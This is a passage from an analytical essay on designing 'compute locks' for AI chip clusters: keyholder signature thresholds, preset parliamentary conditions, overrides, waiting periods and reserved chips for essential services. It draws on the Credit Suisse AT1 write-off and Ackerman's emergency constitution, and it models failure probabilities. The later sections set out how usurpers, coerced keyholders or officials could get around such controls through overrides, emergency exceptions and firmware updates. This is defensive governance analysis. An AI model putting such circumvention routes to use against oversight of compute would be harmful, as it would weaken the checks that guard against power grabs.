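On 19 March 2023, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs, as part of the bank's emergency takeover by UBS. FINMA (2023) relied on a clause that cancelled the bonds in a "viability event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support. It also relied on an emergency ordinance that the government had amended that day to authorise the write-off.

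About 3,000 people appealed against FINMA's order to write off the bonds. The Federal Administrative Court revoked the order on 1 October 2025, and its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains why. The judges found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital and the state had helped it only with cash. They also found that no statute clearly allowed the write-off and that the same-day amendment was unconstitutional. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the judges noted that Credit Suisse had said in an email on the afternoon of the write-off that the bonds' terms did not permit it.

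FINMA appealed and may still win. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has sided with the authorities in two related cases. It rejected a shareholder's claim for damages and wrote that the crisis justified the use of emergency law, though Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that the court left some questions open. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that in October the court also upheld the cancellation of senior bankers' bonuses, reversing the lower court. The bond case was still pending on 22 October, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

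A trigger based only on the capital ratio wouldn't have fired, since the bank met its capital requirements even as it was failing. Officials could act within a weekend, but investors waited two and a half years for a first ruling on whether the action was legal. A similar delay would be much worse for compute. If keyholders could certify that a condition had been met, an impatient government would press them to interpret it loosely, and a court might correct them long after the government had got what it wanted. The condition would also do little to constrain officials if they could rewrite it on the day they needed it.

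The comparison is limited because Swiss officials were rescuing a bank, and a court can still order compensation for lost bonds, which it can't do for a lost democracy. But the case suggests that keyholders should record their evidence when they certify a condition. In March, the Supreme Court refused to let three of the investors see FINMA's discussions with UBS, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026).

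### Making an override harder than an approval

Designers can let keyholders overrule a preset condition but require more signatures than for an ordinary approval. Suppose that an order needs five of nine signatures if it meets the condition and seven if it doesn't. The chance of a wrongful release is then

(1 − s) × A₅ + s × A₇,

where s is the share of illegitimate orders that the condition stops, and A₅ and A₇ are the chances that at least five or seven keyholders sign one.

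The table keeps the earlier illustrative assumption that a keyholder signs an illegitimate order with probability 0.3 and a legitimate one with probability 0.9. The condition stops 95 per cent of illegitimate orders and 20 per cent of legitimate ones. In the last column, the keyholders no longer judge independently, and all nine give in together 30 per cent of the time.

| Design | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful release if all nine give in together |
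|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine, no condition | 9.9% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Seven of nine, no condition | 0.4% | 5.3% | 30% |
| Condition alone | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Condition plus five of nine, no override | 0.5% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Condition plus five of nine, or seven of nine without it | 0.9% | 1.1% | 30% |

The override is worth including if the keyholders judge independently, because it cuts wrongful refusals from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent and adds less than half a percentage point to wrongful releases. But if the same pressure or argument sways all of them, it raises wrongful releases from 1.5 per cent to 30 per cent, and the system would be better without it.

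A waiting period can make it harder to talk or force keyholders into an override. If an override takes effect only after 14 days, and any signer can withdraw in the meantime, a persuasive lawyer has to keep seven people persuaded for two weeks while others argue back. Someone who kidnaps keyholders has to hold them that long without the authorities finding out. But a waiting period does little against a government that controls the police, and threats to people's careers may work better over two weeks than overnight.

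Emergency powers can also be made harder to renew over time. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay written after the September 11 attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress met. A majority in Congress could then extend the powers for two months. The next two months would require a 60 per cent vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and any later renewal 80 per cent. Leaders could act freely at the start, when speed matters most, but a fairly small minority could eventually end the emergency by blocking renewal.

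Chandra and colleagues instead set the higher threshold for starting an AI agent. Ackerman's schedule fits a contested order better, because extraordinary access becomes more dangerous the longer someone has it.

With 68 per cent of the seats, Orbán's party could have renewed such powers twice but not a third time, so they would have lapsed after a little over four months. A compute lock should calculate the percentage from all the seats, not just the votes cast. Germany's Enabling Act passed in 1933 by 444 votes to 94, or more than 82 per cent of the votes, which would have cleared even Ackerman's highest threshold. But those 444 votes were under 69 per cent of the 647 seats, because the government had kept many opponents out.

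Four months is probably too long for a very large cluster, so a compute version might use two-week steps. In a long war, Ackerman's schedule would also let just over a fifth of the legislators cut off compute that the country needed.

### Keeping essential services running

When a licence expires, chips could fall back to what Aarne and Petrie call a "baseline ruleset" instead of stopping entirely. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with slow connections to other chips, or permanently allow jobs that the authorities had once approved, such as running a model they had found safe. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. Countries might also separate the chips that develop new AI from those that run existing systems, and give approvers a veto only over the development chips.

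These distinctions are better suited to stopping dangerous research than to stopping power grabs. A usurper may not need to train anything, because a model that the authorities approved for office work could also read the opposition's email. The fallback would therefore need to limit the amount of compute as well as the kind of work. Operators could do that fairly simply by reserving 5,000 of a cluster's 100,000 chips for hospitals, power grids and emergency services, with separate keys and longer licences. Anyone who seized the building would then be able to use only those 5,000 chips.

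Graded locks may also make keyholders more willing to refuse, since nobody could accuse them of switching off a hospital. Chandra and his co-authors similarly want any halt to be a pause followed by a review, partly because companies would be more likely to accept this than an instant kill switch.

### Four designs in four cases

The combinations are easier to judge against alternatives in particular situations. Consider four designs for the same cluster:

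- **Discretion only.** Any five of nine keyholders can release the cluster to a new user. It then keeps running until five sign a stop order.
- **Preset condition.** The chips release compute when they receive a signed record of a two-thirds vote in parliament. There are no keyholders.
- **Full inability.** No key exists that would let the chips do the work that the order requires.
- **Mixed.** A new user needs both the parliamentary vote and five signatures. Seven keyholders can waive the vote after 14 days, and five can release a tenth of the cluster immediately for three days, at most once a month. Five must also sign seven-day licences, which they renew daily. If those expire, only the 5 per cent of chips that serve essential services keep running.

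| Case | Discretion only | Preset condition | Full inability | Mixed | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham emergency, captured legislature | Refuses if at least five keyholders resist | Releases, because the legislature supplies the vote | Refuses | Refuses if at least five keyholders resist; they can also stop later renewals | Who chose the keyholders |
| Real attack, compute needed within hours | Releases if five keyholders are reachable | Refuses until parliament votes | Refuses | Releases a tenth at once; the rest needs a vote or a 14-day wait | How much compute the defence needs |
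| Usurper detains at least five keyholders | No new release, but a released cluster keeps running | No effect on the lock | No effect on the lock | Falls to 5% of the chips within seven days | Whether captors can force people to sign |
| Five keyholders collude | They can release or withhold everything | No effect on the lock | No effect on the lock | They can release a tenth for three days, or cut the cluster to 5% | Whether two more join them |

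In the sham emergency, the mixed design is at first no safer than discretion alone. The captured legislature supplies the vote, which leaves the keyholders as the only check, and they will probably sign if that legislature also appointed them. Weekly expiry gives them a chance to reconsider, and Ackerman's rising thresholds could end the release even if they never did. A lock that nobody can override resists best, but only for the life of the chips, and a legislature willing to wait can pay for a new cluster without the lock.

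Keyholder discretion is clearly the best design for a real attack, although too few keyholders might be reachable if the attack cut communications. The mixed design works if a tenth of the cluster is enough for the first three days. Parliament could also reduce the problem by approving defensive uses in peacetime, so nobody would have to judge a new order during an attack. An emergency exception to the preset condition would also allow a faster response, but the leader in the sham emergency would use it too.

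When the keyholders are detained, the mixed design does better than discretion because nobody has to sign a stop order. This holds only if the captors can't get signatures. If they can force five people to sign every day, they keep whatever the cluster was already running. They could use the whole cluster for a new purpose with a compliant parliament, or with seven signatures and a two-week wait. The expiry that works against a usurper would also let a foreign enemy shut down 95 per cent of the cluster by capturing five keyholders.

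A preset condition has no keyholders who could collude, but the clerk who signs parliament's records could become the weak point instead. In the mixed design, five colluding keyholders can't release most of the cluster, but they can refuse to renew its licence and demand something in return. Aarne and Petrie's lower threshold for extensions would limit such blackmail. If three signatures were enough to renew work that was already running, seven keyholders would have to collude to stop it. But the usurper who had detained the keyholders would then need to force only three of them to sign.

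### The override becomes the target

A mixed design gives an attacker several ways in. Suppose there are three: a false certificate, an override and misuse of the emergency release. If each has a 3 per cent chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97³, or almost 9 per cent. A sensible attacker would also study all three beforehand and concentrate on the weakest.

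Officials who want to get around an automatic refusal will often use an exception that the designers added for good reasons. A leader who can't get a parliamentary vote may announce a cyberattack, ask for the tenth of the cluster reserved for emergencies, and do the same again the next month. A ministry may describe its surveillance system as an essential service and move it onto the chips that never lock. Designers can limit the damage by capping each exception and publishing every use of it. They could also require seven signatures for a second emergency release within a year.

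An override also brings back the pressure on keyholders that automatic refusal was supposed to remove. Once seven keyholders can release the compute, anyone who wants it released has a reason to threaten them again, or to argue with them, because a lawyer can always claim that the current case is the exception the override was made for.

Requiring a second group to approve an override would help more than requiring more signatures from the keyholders. Suppose a separate panel, perhaps of foreign judges, also had to consent, and would approve 20 per cent of illegitimate orders and 90 per cent of legitimate ones. If all nine keyholders still gave in together 30 per cent of the time, wrongful releases would fall from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the keyholders decided independently, wrongful refusals would rise from about 1 per cent to 3 per cent. That seems a good trade for a cluster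 that could help someone seize a country, provided the panel is independent and can meet quickly.

Changes to the rules need the same protection as exceptions to them, as the Swiss government's same-day amendment suggests. If an exception takes seven signatures and two weeks, but a firmware update takes five signatures and an hour, anyone who wants the compute will seek a firmware update instead.
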